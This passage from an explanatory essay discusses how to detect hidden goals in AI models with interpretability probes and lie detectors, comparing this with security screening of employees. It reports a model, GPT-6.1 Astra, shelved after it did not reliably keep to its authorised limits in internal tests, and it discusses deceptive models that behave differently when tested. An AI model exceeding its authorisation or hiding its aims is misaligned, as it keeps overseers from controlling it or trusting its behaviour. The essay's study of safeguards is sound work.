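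### When a model fails

Even with the strict test, 72 percent of the models that failed would be loyal. Scrapping all the models that failed would therefore be wasteful, but releasing them all would make the test pointless. The National Research Council advised treating an employee's failed test as a reason to investigate, and that advice suits models well. Nanda proposes a similar sequence for models already in use, in which a probe that needs little compute checks everything and a more compute-intensive test follows when the probe detects something suspicious.

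OpenAI faced such a decision in September 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving a model is easier than suspending an officer, because OpenAI could withhold the model without first proving that it had a hidden aim.

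The decision doesn't show that a company would act on inspection alone. OpenAI's testers had reportedly seen the model exceed its limits, and that evidence is more like Hanssen's searches for his own name than a polygraph chart. A company would find it harder to shelve a model that behaved perfectly but had suspicious activations. In the comments on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a researcher who works on containing untrustworthy models doubted that anyone could convince others they had caught a deceptive AI without behavioural evidence.

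A company in that position could delay the release and ask a separate team to look for the suspected aim by other methods. It could also retrain the model until the warning disappeared, but that would be the worst response if the warning was correct, because it might remove the only sign of the problem without fixing the problem.

Developers can set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Cooney and colleagues sketch a safety case for their "strong hope" of 95 percent confidence that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Developers would have to show that their lie detector succeeded on models whose real beliefs they knew, that those models were as hard to catch as a leading company's own model might be, and that the model being assessed did not behave differently because it recognised the test. Cooney and colleagues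 consider claims this strong well beyond current lie detectors.

Even a successful argument of this kind would leave up to a 5 percent chance that the model had the goal, so a safety case would also need to cover what happens if the inspection is wrong. Amodei recommends monitoring models while people use them and publishing any problems found. Developers could also borrow the "need to know" rule from security clearances and give a model only the files and permissions it needs for its current task, however well it did in its inspection.
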